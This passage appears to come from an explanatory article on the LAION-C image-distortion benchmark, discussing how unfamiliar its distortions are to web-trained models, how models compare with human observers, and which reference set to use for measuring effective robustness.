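The team ran this experiment to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. The results also show how much familiarity with the distortions can look like robustness. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on the six distortions rose by about 30 points, while accuracy on undistorted images stayed almost the same. If ImageNet accuracy were the reference, the model would be much higher relative to the accuracy trend than before, because it had trained on the test set's distortions. LAION models gain accuracy on sketches in much the same way.

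### How unfamiliar are they?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. Besides searching for similar images, they compared the two test sets on the same 16 classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-C had leveled off among the better models, while accuracy on LAION-C was lower and varied much more. This is weak evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and the team had tuned the distortions so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance at the highest intensity.

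They also measured the distance between whole collections of images, using features from a CLIP-trained encoder. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This distance doesn't depend on whether models classify the images correctly, so it is better evidence than difficulty. But it compares the overall distribution of features, so a few thousand photo mosaics among 400 million images would barely change it. Photo mosaics and glitch art do exist on the web, and training on a small share of renditions was enough to make CLIP much better at them. The distortions are therefore probably rare in LAION, but the distance can't show that they are absent.

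Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including many trained on web data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also had 19 people classify a total of 11,400 images in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. On mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, the best models and the best people did about equally well, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had been much better than models.

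These results are good evidence that some current models can handle distortions they have rarely or never seen. The comparison with people is less conclusive, because the short viewing time may have lowered people's scores, and a group of 58 models has more chances to produce a high top score than a group of 19 people. Models and people also made mistakes on different images. On a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4.

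### The reference set still matters

Li and colleagues report accuracy, not effective robustness. To measure effective robustness on LAION-C, researchers would still need a reference set. If they used ImageNet's validation set, it would still favor ImageNet classifiers over zero-shot CLIP and, to a lesser degree, over web-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The mismatch should also matter less on LAION-C than on ImageNet-Sketch. Every image in LAION-C is a distorted ImageNet validation photograph, so ImageNet's annotators chose the pictures in both the reference and shifted sets. If ImageNet classifiers do better on the typical views those annotators preferred, they should keep some of that advantage on the distorted images. The advantage would then partly cancel out when the two sets are compared, instead of making CLIP look more robust.

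LAION-C would also avoid most of the over-control problem in Shi and colleagues' multi-reference evaluation, because their LAION test set should contain hardly any images with LAION-C's distortions. But the plane they fit could still hide a real difference in robustness, however unfamiliar the shifted images are.
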